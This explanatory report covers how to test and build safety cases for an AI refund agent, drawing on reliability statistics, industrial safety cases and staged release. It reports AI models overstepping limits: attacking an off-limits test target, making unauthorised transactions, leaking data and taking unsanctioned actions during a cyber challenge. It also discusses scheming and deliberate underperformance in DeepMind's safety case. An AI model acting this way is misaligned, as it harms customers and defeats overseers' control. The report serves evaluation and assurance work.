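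OpenAI found the opposite ranking in a different test. It gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and placed an easier but inappropriate target in the surrounding test software. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI also ran this test without cyber safeguards, so the classifiers alone can't explain the reversal. The two tests had different tasks and instructions and counted different actions as violations. Someone who saw only one test could choose a different model from someone who saw only the other.

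OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's result of zero attacks doesn't show that it would respect every boundary in real use. AISI's 29.2% is also specific to its test, and customers should not expect that rate with safeguards on. Testing without safeguards is still useful because it shows what the safeguards have to stop and what might happen if they failed.

Even a small change to the rules can have a large effect. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, ran 33,924 games in which three AI agents decided how much to contribute towards a shared target. If they fell short, a rule determined which agents the game eliminated. Chen compared five rules across seven sets of models. Within each set, changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points. The safest rule for one set was the most dangerous for four others. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.1,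 naming the agent that would bear the loss raised the rate at which the group sacrificed it from 22% to 81%, although the payoffs were the same.

These games are stylised, and a refund agent that works alone has no rivals to eliminate. But they show why the retailer can't assume one extra sentence in the agent's instructions is harmless.

A mistake in the test setup can also distort the result. In a later AISI test, models had to take over a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. But a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the test was easier than AISI intended.

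The retailer should therefore record the exact model version, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards with every result. The main test should use the configuration that it plans to release. If the team tested with a $50 cap and a clerk checking payments, the results are weak evidence of how an unattended agent that can refund $500 will behave.

### The limits of testing very reliable systems

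When a system's failure could kill people, the amount of testing required can be impossible to carry out. Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years.

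Predicting reliability from a record of fixes didn't solve the problem. In one program Butler and Finelli studied, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed faults. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini asked how confident someone should be after seeing a system run without failure. They concluded that, without other evidence, a failure-free period gives only about an even chance that the system will run without failure for another period of the same length. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their work alongside IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate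 extremely high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood also concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

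The refund criterion is much easier to test. Butler and Finelli class a system as having low reliability if it fails more than once in 1,000 hours. An agent that handled 20,000 cases a month and made one error in 10,000 would fail about once every 360 hours, so tests can measure the reliability the retailer requires. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be run quickly in tests. The agent fits this exception because the retailer can run many simulated cases at once.

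Checking the answers may take longer than running the tests, as Butler and Finelli noted. If a clerk needed two minutes per case, 29,956 cases would take about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work. The retailer could automate the comparison with payment records and have clerks check only questions of entitlement.

Agents that do longer tasks are far more expensive to test. In AISI's network test, the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. At that price, 29,956 runs would cost about $5 million.

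### Evidence that doesn't come from testing the agent

The usual reply to these limits of testing is that tests don't have to supply all the evidence. Engineers can also analyse the design, draw on earlier evidence and enforce restrictions from outside the agent. Before release, somebody has to assemble this evidence into an argument that covers each kind of failure.

Design analysis works best when engineers have planned for it. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that mathematical verification is practical only if the system is designed for it, and that a reliability model should contain few interacting parts. Nobody can currently verify a large language model this way, but the retailer can put its most important rules in a small conventional program between the agent and the payment system. Programmers could list and check every path through the part that enforces the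 $500 cap.

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new tests. If the retailer judged the record of a similar agent to be equivalent to 10,000 clean cases, it would need about 20,000 more to reach the same limit. The 10,000 is a judgement, and it should be much lower if the earlier agent used a different model or returns policy. Better benchmark scores don't justify a large reduction either. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even though accuracy rose.

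Adding a second AI model to check the first can prevent fewer errors than their separate error rates suggest. If each model made the wrong decision in 1 case in 100, both would be wrong in 1 case in 10,000 only if their mistakes were unrelated. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each received a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. Two language models may also misread the same ambiguous message, so the retailer would have to test them together.

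Enforced limits are stronger than instructions. OpenAI tested its models in simulated offices, using ambiguous requests designed to provoke mistakes. It then repeated the tests with a policy on when the model should ask the user for approval. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. The policy didn't reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. These rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, but a retailer that relied on a written instruction to prevent data leaks would be taking a serious risk.

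The database software itself blocks disclosure, so this protection doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. Similarly, if the payment system rejects a second refund for the same order, the agent can't issue one, however persuasive the customer is. Once both controls had passed hostile tests, the team could focus the large task test on mistakes that the software can't block, such as a refund for a parcel that the customer never sent back.

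## Safety cases in other industries and for AI agents

Test results, design analysis and enforced limits each support a different conclusion about the refund agent, and a safety case is needed to show that together they justify releasing it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a checklist of good practice or a folder of test reports doesn't qualify, because a safety case must include an argument for why the evidence is sufficient. Whoever writes a safety case has to treat the system as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

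### How a safety case works

The argument starts from a top claim, which states the outcome and the conditions under which it holds. The retailer's top claim might be that the refund agent, in the configuration the team tested, can handle 20,000 requests a month for the next three months while staying within the retailer's risk criteria. "The refund agent is safe" would be too vague to test.

The writers divide the top claim into sub-claims, and keep dividing until each one is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. They also have to justify each division. If they divide severe failures into wrong refunds and disclosures, they need a reason to believe there is no other kind of severe failure.

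A case also lists its assumptions, which are statements it relies on without proof, such as that next month's requests will resemble last month's. It should also list defeaters, which are reasons that, if true, would undo a claim. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, as when a customer gets two refunds for an order although the payment system is supposed to prevent it. Others only weaken the evidence. For example, if a tester graded the results carelessly, the agent may still be accurate, but those results are not reliable evidence that it is.

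Suppose the refund agent has passed its 300 task tests, and testers have attacked the payment and database controls without getting past them. A small safety case might then look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment system rejects a second refund for the same order | Code review and hostile tests | A replacement order has a new number | Yes, if the tests included replacement orders |
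| The agent issues fewer than 1 wrong refund in 10,000 cases | 300 tests without a failure | Only three tests involved missing parcels | No |
| The agent cannot disclose another customer's data | Database returns only the logged-in customer's records; hostile tests | Data remains from an earlier conversation | Yes, if testers checked for leftover data |
| The agent has no other way to cause severe harm | Past complaints and a workshop with clerks | Agents can fail in ways that clerks don't | Partly |

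The claim about the rate of wrong refunds is not adequately supported, because 300 clean tests can show only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. Putting the claim and the evidence side by side makes this gap obvious, whereas a report saying that the agent "passed all 300 tests" could hide it. The team can run the tens of thousands of extra tests it needs or change the claim. For instance, the agent could draft refunds for clerks to approve, but the case would then need evidence that the clerks catch its mistakes. A complete case would also cover valid refund requests that the agent refuses.

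Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, someone inside or outside the organisation reviews it, and the decision-maker uses it. At the retailer, the project team could write the case and the risk owner could decide, but the reviewer should be someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

### Nuclear power and offshore oil

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally showed that a system was safe by following design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led critics to question this approach, because a company could follow the rules without thoroughly examining its own system's safety.

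The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Under the current licensing system, the company that runs a nuclear site writes the case and arranges for people outside the project to assess it. Specialists at the Office for Nuclear Regulation then examine the parts they consider most important, and the company needs the regulator's permission for major steps such as starting up a reactor. The company must also review the case periodically, because equipment ages and engineers learn more about how it fails.

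Offshore oil companies in Britain had to adopt safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster. In July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed the North Sea platform, which Occidental Petroleum operated, and killed 167 people. The day crew had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night crew didn't know and started the pump, and the escaping gas caught fire.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, held a 13-month inquiry and made 106 recommendations (Vielvoye, 1990). The government accepted them all. The main one, according to Barrell (1992), was to make a single body, a division of HSE, responsible for offshore safety. Cullen also blamed poor safety awareness and a failure to give safety priority. Energy Voice quotes him as saying that the tone managers set often shapes the workforce's practices and values.

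Regulations that became law in 1992 require the operator or owner of every installation in British waters to submit a safety case to HSE for acceptance. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* explains that the case must describe how the company manages health and safety and controls the hazards that could cause a major accident. The case therefore has to cover matters such as how one shift tells the next about a missing valve, which a rule about pump strength would not cover. After HSE accepts the case, the company still bears the risk and remains responsible for running the installation safely.

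The retailer has no regulator to accept its safety case, but it can still copy the practice of having some people write the argument and others decide whether it is good enough.

### Aviation type certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new model of aircraft, its manufacturer must obtain a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the aviation regulator's existing rules. The regulator and the manufacturer first settle which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show compliance with each one, for example by calculation, a laboratory test or a test flight. The manufacturer then does this work and the regulator checks it. If the aircraft has an unusual feature that the rules don't cover, the regulator can add special conditions.

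Set rules preserve the lessons of past accidents and hold every manufacturer to the same standard. A safety case gives applicants more freedom, because they choose the argument as well as produce the evidence. The two approaches overlap, since aircraft manufacturers working under set rules must also analyse how failures could combine and meet numerical targets such as the one-in-a-billion limit. In both systems, the applicant knows far more about the design than the reviewer does.

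Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of review that depends too much on the applicant. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing employees to check much of the design on its behalf. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not. A House of Representatives committee concluded that Boeing employees acting for the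 FAA had an inherent conflict of interest.

A retailer that buys an agent could repeat this mistake if the vendor writes the tests, runs them and summarises the results. The retailer should at least run some tests itself and require the vendor to report every change to the model, instructions or permissions, because otherwise the reviewer may approve a version of the agent that has already been replaced.

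### Cases that justify a decision already taken

The most damaging criticism of safety cases came from *The Nimrod Review*, an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft. The aircraft, an RAF Nimrod, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up its safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

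Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reprints his conclusion that a careful case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the writers collected old design documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh, and that the ministry accepted the result with little challenge.

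In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed other faults in military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language and too little input from the people who operated the equipment. His review had proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", presumably to make writers look for danger instead of reassurance. The UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator set up after the review, reports that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one.

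Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the method itself encourages such failures. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) compares how regulators judge safety and what evidence they require. Her main objection is that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* discussion (2014), Andrew Rae summarised her further point that a regulator who reads such a case may adopt the writers' way of thinking instead of acting as their opponent.

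A safety case can also take up time that engineers should spend on the system. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments about safety but do little to improve it. The same could easily happen at the retailer if it announces a launch date and then asks the team for a safety case only the week before. The team would probably cite the 300 clean tests instead of looking for a test that the agent fails.

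### Making it harder to look only for confirmation

One reply to Leveson is that engineers should begin the safety case while they can still change the design. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins deny that people write safety cases only at the end of development, though they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Starting early helps because the writers don't yet have a finished product to defend. If the retailer's team had to support the disclosure claim before building the agent, it would have a good reason to restrict database access, whereas after the build it might argue that the existing access was safe enough.

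Defenders also want writers to list defeaters, so that a reviewer can see which doubts the writers considered and how they answered them. This is useful only if the list includes serious doubts. A team can easily write down five minor problems, solve them all and leave out the one that would delay the launch.

A reviewer from outside the team can look for what the team left out, preferably by trying to show that the system is unsafe. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but according to Human Factors 101, the review regretted that neither QinetiQ nor the ministry had asked "some intelligent questions". An independent reviewer also needs enough time, technical knowledge and the authority to reject the case.

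Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, objected on the System Safety Mailing List that confirmation bias isn't specific to safety cases. He asked why, if it were such a big problem, it didn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf. A contributor to the list's *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* thread said that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and that he saw no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases. The 737 MAX crashes a few years later made aviation a less reassuring comparison, but they also suggest that abolishing safety cases wouldn't solve the problem.

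Neither supporters nor critics of safety cases have much data. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and say such evidence is hard to produce. Most practitioners consider them effective, but people who write safety cases for a living aren't neutral judges. The argument for using them therefore rests more on the reasoning above than on a measured fall in accidents.

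### What AI safety cases have lost

Researchers and developers took up safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, in about 2024. Feakins and colleagues argue that these researchers and developers adopted the name and the basic idea but lost much of the older practice. This weakens their justification for using safety cases, because they point to the use of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation, and that record supports their approach only if they use the methods behind it.

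The most important thing missing from AI safety cases is work over the whole life of the system. In older industries, engineers develop the case from the start of a project and maintain it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model and justify its release on the grounds that evaluators found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test engines against bird strikes, but they rely mainly on decisions made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm. An AI developer could similarly record how it chose training data to limit dangerous knowledge, or why it judged a new model design worth the risk.

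AI safety cases also tend to skip hazard analysis, which means working out systematically what could cause harm and how. Writers often begin with a catastrophe and ask whether the model could cause it. One influential framework defines catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. If the retailer's safety case covered only catastrophes, it would ignore every wrong refund and every disclosed address.

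Some cases also omit the argument that links the evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published example that supports the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence. The example gives no reason why its test results would rule out a new kind of attack.

Older safety-case practice also requires someone to record the residual risk and decide whether to accept it or pay for more safeguards. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1% in their tests. A model schemes when it covertly pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. The scheming that remains is a residual risk, and a safety case should record who accepted it and why.

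Feakins and colleagues illustrate the kind of safety case they want with a sample covering two hazards, dangerous weapons knowledge and a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. For each hazard, the sample has separate claims about development, deployment and monitoring after release. Its evidence comes from published research rather than from one real system, so it shows what a better case might contain but not that a developer could complete one. They also admit that many quantitative methods from older industries may not work well on AI systems this complex and uncertain.

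The retailer can follow only part of this advice. It can start its safety case when it designs the agent's permissions. But it had no say in how the developer trained the model, so it depends on the developer to supply the part of the argument that covers training.

### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind first argued that a model would need both situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is and how people oversee it, and the ability to act unseen as well as the most skilled humans can. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

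Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They also read DeepMind's safety framework and the published summary of the model, but they couldn't tell whether the case had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research. The case could only have justified the release if it informed that decision, and it would then have to meet a much higher standard than a research paper.

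The scope of the case was also unclear. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They didn't know whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. The case covered internal deployment, which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

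The reviewers then looked for ways severe harm could occur without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything in either case, because the harmful change had already passed the normal controls. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike crash is a serious problem for DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth.

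DeepMind's tests provided moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack this ability in real use. The same was true of situational awareness. Part of the difficulty is that a model might deliberately underperform, and the reviewers found no proof that Gemini hadn't.

DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself but maintained that its conclusion would hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it hadn't estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the original case. In these, they criticised its use of test results, its reliance on human oversight and its lack of evidence about how the organisation managed safety. They argued, for example, that an AI system can produce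 more work than people can realistically check, and that the people checking it may start to trust the system too much when they are tired.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, and had little contact with DeepMind. They may therefore have criticised the company for omitting evidence that existed but wasn't public. They praised it for publishing an unusually explicit argument and attributed the argument's weaknesses to the state of the field. Still, outsiders found important gaps in about four person-months of work. If a vendor releases a new model every few months, a customer could barely finish such a review before the next version arrived.

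### Using a safety case to change the decision

A company that builds on a frontier model might hope to reuse the developer's safety case. Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, who both worked on the DeepMind review, tested this idea with another team in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). They invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software faster.

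DeepMind's case was of little use to RobotCorp. It covered only Google's own use of the model and relied on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. By the reviewers' definition, it also dealt with losses above $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's $10 million limit. The case still had unanswered defeaters.

The team therefore wrote a new case. Its top claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm meant any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million over the lifetime of products containing the agent's code. The team divided the permitted probability between different causes:

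- human malice: 1 in 20,000;
- mistakes without malice or scheming: 1 in 40,000;
- scheming by the agent: 1 in 40,000.

These add up to 1 in 10,000. One level down, the draft assigns the entire scheming allowance to harm from product code, which leaves nothing for harm the agent might do directly to RobotCorp's own systems. The team acknowledged that it hadn't settled this division. It also hadn't derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 from anything, and recorded this as a defeater.

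For the risk of harmful product code, the case relied mainly on controls around the agent. The robot would have physical limits that software couldn't override. Every code change would need an approved purpose and would have to pass several different checking tools. Safety-relevant changes would also need two human reviewers, who would first read the change without the agent's explanation. Other software would search for harmful behaviour spread over several changes. If the model, its supporting software or its permissions changed, the agent could propose code but not add it to the product until the company had retested the agent.

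Under each of these checks on the code, the team marked the evidence "to be gathered". The case could not justify deployment, so the team changed the decision. The head of product development would now decide whether to pay for the controls and the evidence, rather than whether to deploy the agent. That decision is much easier to reverse, but the team admitted that even this smaller decision required comparing the cost of the controls with the time the agent would save, which they hadn't done.

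The refund agent's case could have the same effect. If the case lacks evidence only for its claim about the rate of wrong refunds, the risk owner can fund the missing tests without claiming that the agent is ready. A template that offers only "approve" or "reject" would make this harder.

Barrett and colleagues also propose a written statement to show whether the decision-maker understands the case. In it, the decision-maker shows that they can reason about the case, explain it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and say how to revise it. In one test, an expert plants an error in the case and asks the decision-maker to find it. The statement also lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, the retailer's risk owner doesn't need to know how the database restricts access, but does need to know why the tests don't support the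 claim about wrong refunds.

The RobotCorp trial is only weak evidence for this method. Four people played the roles over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's own developer. They designed tests of understanding but never gave them to a decision-maker, and they did not compare the method with an ordinary safety review. The trial shows that a team can apply the method and discover problems with it, but not that it leads to better decisions.

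### When nobody knows all the hazards

Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers developed them for mature systems, and they are less useful when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. If it looks thorough anyway, it may create a false sense of safety, especially about rare but very harmful failures.

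Buhl and colleagues see rapid change as a reason to use safety cases, because fixed rules go out of date while a safety case lets developers choose methods that suit their current system. They also admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous abilities. Being able to choose a method helps little if none of the available methods would find the hazard.

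The RobotCorp trial gives some support to both sides. After drafting their case, the team compared it with official British guidance on employees who misuse their access. They found that they had barely considered leaks of commercial secrets and had overlooked that the agent might influence staff. This systematic search uncovered the gaps, but only after a team with experience in safety engineering had missed them.

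The doubt is less serious for an agent with narrow, enforced permissions. The retailer doesn't have to imagine every reason why its agent might try to refund $5,000, because the payment system would reject the payment regardless. The claim that the agent has no other way to cause severe harm is harder to support, and would be much harder if the retailer let the agent write and run its own programs.

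## Limited release as a way to gather missing evidence

The refund agent's safety case lacks evidence that the agent would issue fewer than 1 wrong refund in 10,000 real cases. A limited release could supply some of that evidence if the retailer relaxes the restrictions in stages. Each stage can reveal failures that the previous one could not, but it also exposes customers to more of the agent's mistakes.

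| Stage | What it can reveal | Exposure | Advance when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: the agent proposes refunds and clerks decide every case | Error rate on real requests | Customers' data, which the agent reads | 29,956 cases pass without a wrong proposal | The agent reaches data or tools it should not have |
| Approval: the agent talks to customers, but a clerk approves each payment | Customers' reactions, and how many mistakes clerks catch | Customers and the retailer, if a clerk misses a mistake | The error rate holds up in live conversations | Clerks miss too many deliberate errors |
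| Small share: 200 cases a month, a $50 cap and no approval | Common failures that approval hid | 200 customers and at most $10,000 a month | The trial reaches its end date cleanly and a practice shutdown works | One wrong refund or any disclosure |
| Wider use: all 20,000 cases | Rare failures and effects of volume | Every customer who asks for a refund | Not applicable | Six wrong refunds in a month or any disclosure |

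### Observing the agent without letting it act

In the first stage, often called shadow mode, the agent receives each request as it arrives and records the refund it would pay, while a clerk deals with the customer as usual. The retailer needs 29,956 clean results. At 20,000 cases a month, it would observe that many cases in just over six weeks.

The clerks' decisions also make grading faster. If the agent and the clerk disagreed in 2% of cases, somebody would have to examine only those cases, about 600 in total, which would take 20 hours at two minutes each. Checking every case would take 1,000 hours.

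The clerks are an imperfect standard, however. If they issue a wrong refund in 1 case in 500, as assumed earlier, they make 20 times as many mistakes as the retailer would allow the agent, so many disagreements will be the clerk's fault. The agent and the clerk may also agree because both have misread the returns policy, so a senior clerk should check a random sample of the cases where they agree.

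Observation cannot show the effects of the agent's own actions. Huo and colleagues describe an agent's work as a feedback loop, in which each action changes the environment that the agent responds to next. In shadow mode, the clerk's actions change the environment instead. The customer answers the clerk's questions, so nobody learns how the customer would have answered the agent's. The agent's proposed refunds never reach the payment system, so the test cannot show whether it would resend a payment that timed out. Observation might also have missed the failure that the Delta passenger described, because the assistant would never have cancelled a real flight.

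Customers are safer at this stage than at any later one, but the agent still reads their names, addresses and orders. If a vendor runs the model, that information may leave the retailer's systems. The team should therefore finish testing the database barrier before observation starts and give the agent no technical means of making a payment.

### Approval can become routine

Once a clerk has to approve each payment, the agent can talk to customers and its decisions can have real effects. The retailer can still put all 20,000 cases through the agent, so this stage is better than a small unsupervised trial for measuring how often it is wrong in live conversations. The team should count the agent's wrong proposals separately from the wrong refunds customers receive, because the number of wrong refunds also depends on the clerks.

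Suppose the agent proposes 40 wrong refunds a month. If clerks catch half of them, 20 get through. To meet the criterion of fewer than two, the clerks would have to catch more than 95%. Checking 20,000 cases carefully, at two minutes each, would also take about 667 hours a month, the work of roughly four full-time clerks. A manager who expected the agent to save money will be tempted to ask for faster approvals.

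Several executives told ITPro that approval easily becomes a rubber stamp. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware said that employees who face a long queue with little explanation will "just click through" and may take the blame. Daria Hvizdalova, who wants a named owner for every agent, regards a 99% approval rate as a probable sign of rubber-stamping. Janet Bastiman of Napier AI also treats an override rate near zero as a warning.

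These are opinions from people who sell software, and the approval rate is ambiguous because an agent that makes one mistake in 10,000 cases deserves approval 99.99% of the time. The retailer can find out more by putting deliberate errors into the queue and using software to stop them from reaching customers. If clerks catch 60 out of 100, they would probably catch about 60% of similar mistakes by the agent, and about 16 of the 40 wrong refunds would still get through. Clerks would also need to see the order and any earlier refunds, and rejecting a proposal should take no more effort than approving it.

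Luciana Rousseau of the recruitment company Morson Group told ITPro that reviewers should concentrate on exceptions, serious consequences and unusual behaviour. This is a better use of the clerks' time than checking every $10 refund. But if clerks see only exceptions, the agent is handling every other case without approval, and the retailer should count those cases in the next stage.

### A small live trial can detect only common failures

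In the third stage, the agent pays refunds itself in 200 randomly chosen cases a month, capped at $50 each. The direct loss cannot exceed $10,000 a month, but such a small trial provides little evidence about the error rate. An agent that fails 1% of cases has a 13% chance of completing all 200 without a failure, because 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13. An agent that fails 0.1% of cases has an 82% chance. The agent in the earlier example, which mishandles 1 in 50 disputes over missing parcels, has an overall failure rate of 0.1%, so the trial would probably miss its weakness.

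At 200 cases a month, the retailer would need about twelve and a half years to reach 29,956 cases, and the vendor would have replaced the model many times by then. Doubling the volume every month would be much faster, but the agent would have handled only 25,400 cases after seven months. It would take over the entire workload in the eighth, at about the time the retailer finished proving that it was good enough.

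A small live trial is therefore a poor way to measure a rare failure. The retailer should get that evidence from observation and approval, where it can examine many cases at less risk, and use the live trial to check what depends on the agent acting alone. The retailer might find that customers complain more, that the accounts department can't match the agent's payments to orders, or that the off switch doesn't work. As in testing, good results with small, simple refunds are weak evidence of how the agent will handle larger or harder cases.

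### Some risks appear only at scale

A small trial can miss a risk that depends on volume. If the retailer sends 1% of requests to the agent at random, a fraudster who has found a way to fool it will reach it only about once in 100 attempts. After full release, the fraudster will reach it every time and can tell others. Likewise, the complaints team can easily correct one wrong refund, but hundreds in a weekend could overwhelm the team.

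The staged approach can't remove these risks, because they appear after the stage meant to find them. The retailer can simulate some of them, for example by running 2,000 copies of the same fraudulent request at once. It can also limit the damage by capping total payments per hour and keeping the cap after the trial ends.

Detection matters more at full volume, where weekly audits would be too slow. The retailer also needs immediate signals, such as a jump in the number or average size of refunds. Huo and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, and a way for users to report problems. Customers who receive too much money may not report it, so the retailer shouldn't rely on complaints alone.

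### Deciding in advance when to stop

The team should write down its stopping conditions before the first live case. An agent with a true error rate at the limit of 1 in 10,000 has only a 2% chance of making a wrong refund in 200 cases. One wrong refund is therefore good evidence that the agent is worse than the limit, and the team should stop the trial while somebody investigates. At full volume, the same agent would average two wrong refunds a month and make six or more in less than 2% of months. Six wrong refunds in a month is therefore a reasonable threshold for stopping the agent once it is in wider use, but a single disclosure should stop it at any stage.

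Such rules sometimes stop a good agent. If the trial lasted a year, an agent exactly at the limit would have about a 21% chance of triggering at least one pause. That risk is acceptable if a pause means a few days of work for the clerks, but managers should know about the risk beforehand so that they don't abandon the rule the first time it is inconvenient.

To reverse a release, the retailer must stop new payments and may also have to restore an earlier version of the agent, hand unfinished cases to clerks and correct the accounts the agent changed. It can ask customers to return money, but it can't take back a disclosed address. If it has moved the clerks to other jobs, nobody will be available to take over 20,000 cases, so it should keep enough trained staff until it has good evidence from wider use.

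*AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, gives more detailed advice. It recommends automatic rollback when measured quality falls below a set level, and a test of the rollback procedure every quarter. It also classes a new model, a new category of tools or an increase in autonomy as a high-risk change, which needs automated tests and approval from both a technical lead and a business owner. Moving from one stage of the refund trial to the next would count as a high-risk change.

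AWS puts minor changes to an agent's instructions in its lowest class, which requires automated tests but no human review. This avoids delaying routine work, but it assumes that someone can tell which changes are minor. Chen's games are a reason to doubt that, so a retailer that adopts this system should at least make the automated tests large enough to detect a change in behaviour.

Huo and colleagues suggest that operators try to correct a failed run before rolling back, for example by asking the agent to reflect and try again. This may work well for a coding agent whose changes nobody has used yet. An agent that issues refunds could pay the same refund twice if it retries, so it should not retry unless the payment system blocks duplicates.

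### When a test exposes outsiders

An organisation can start a limited release without realising it. In its July 2026 cybersecurity challenge, AISI deliberately gave the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is available only to approved organisations, took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

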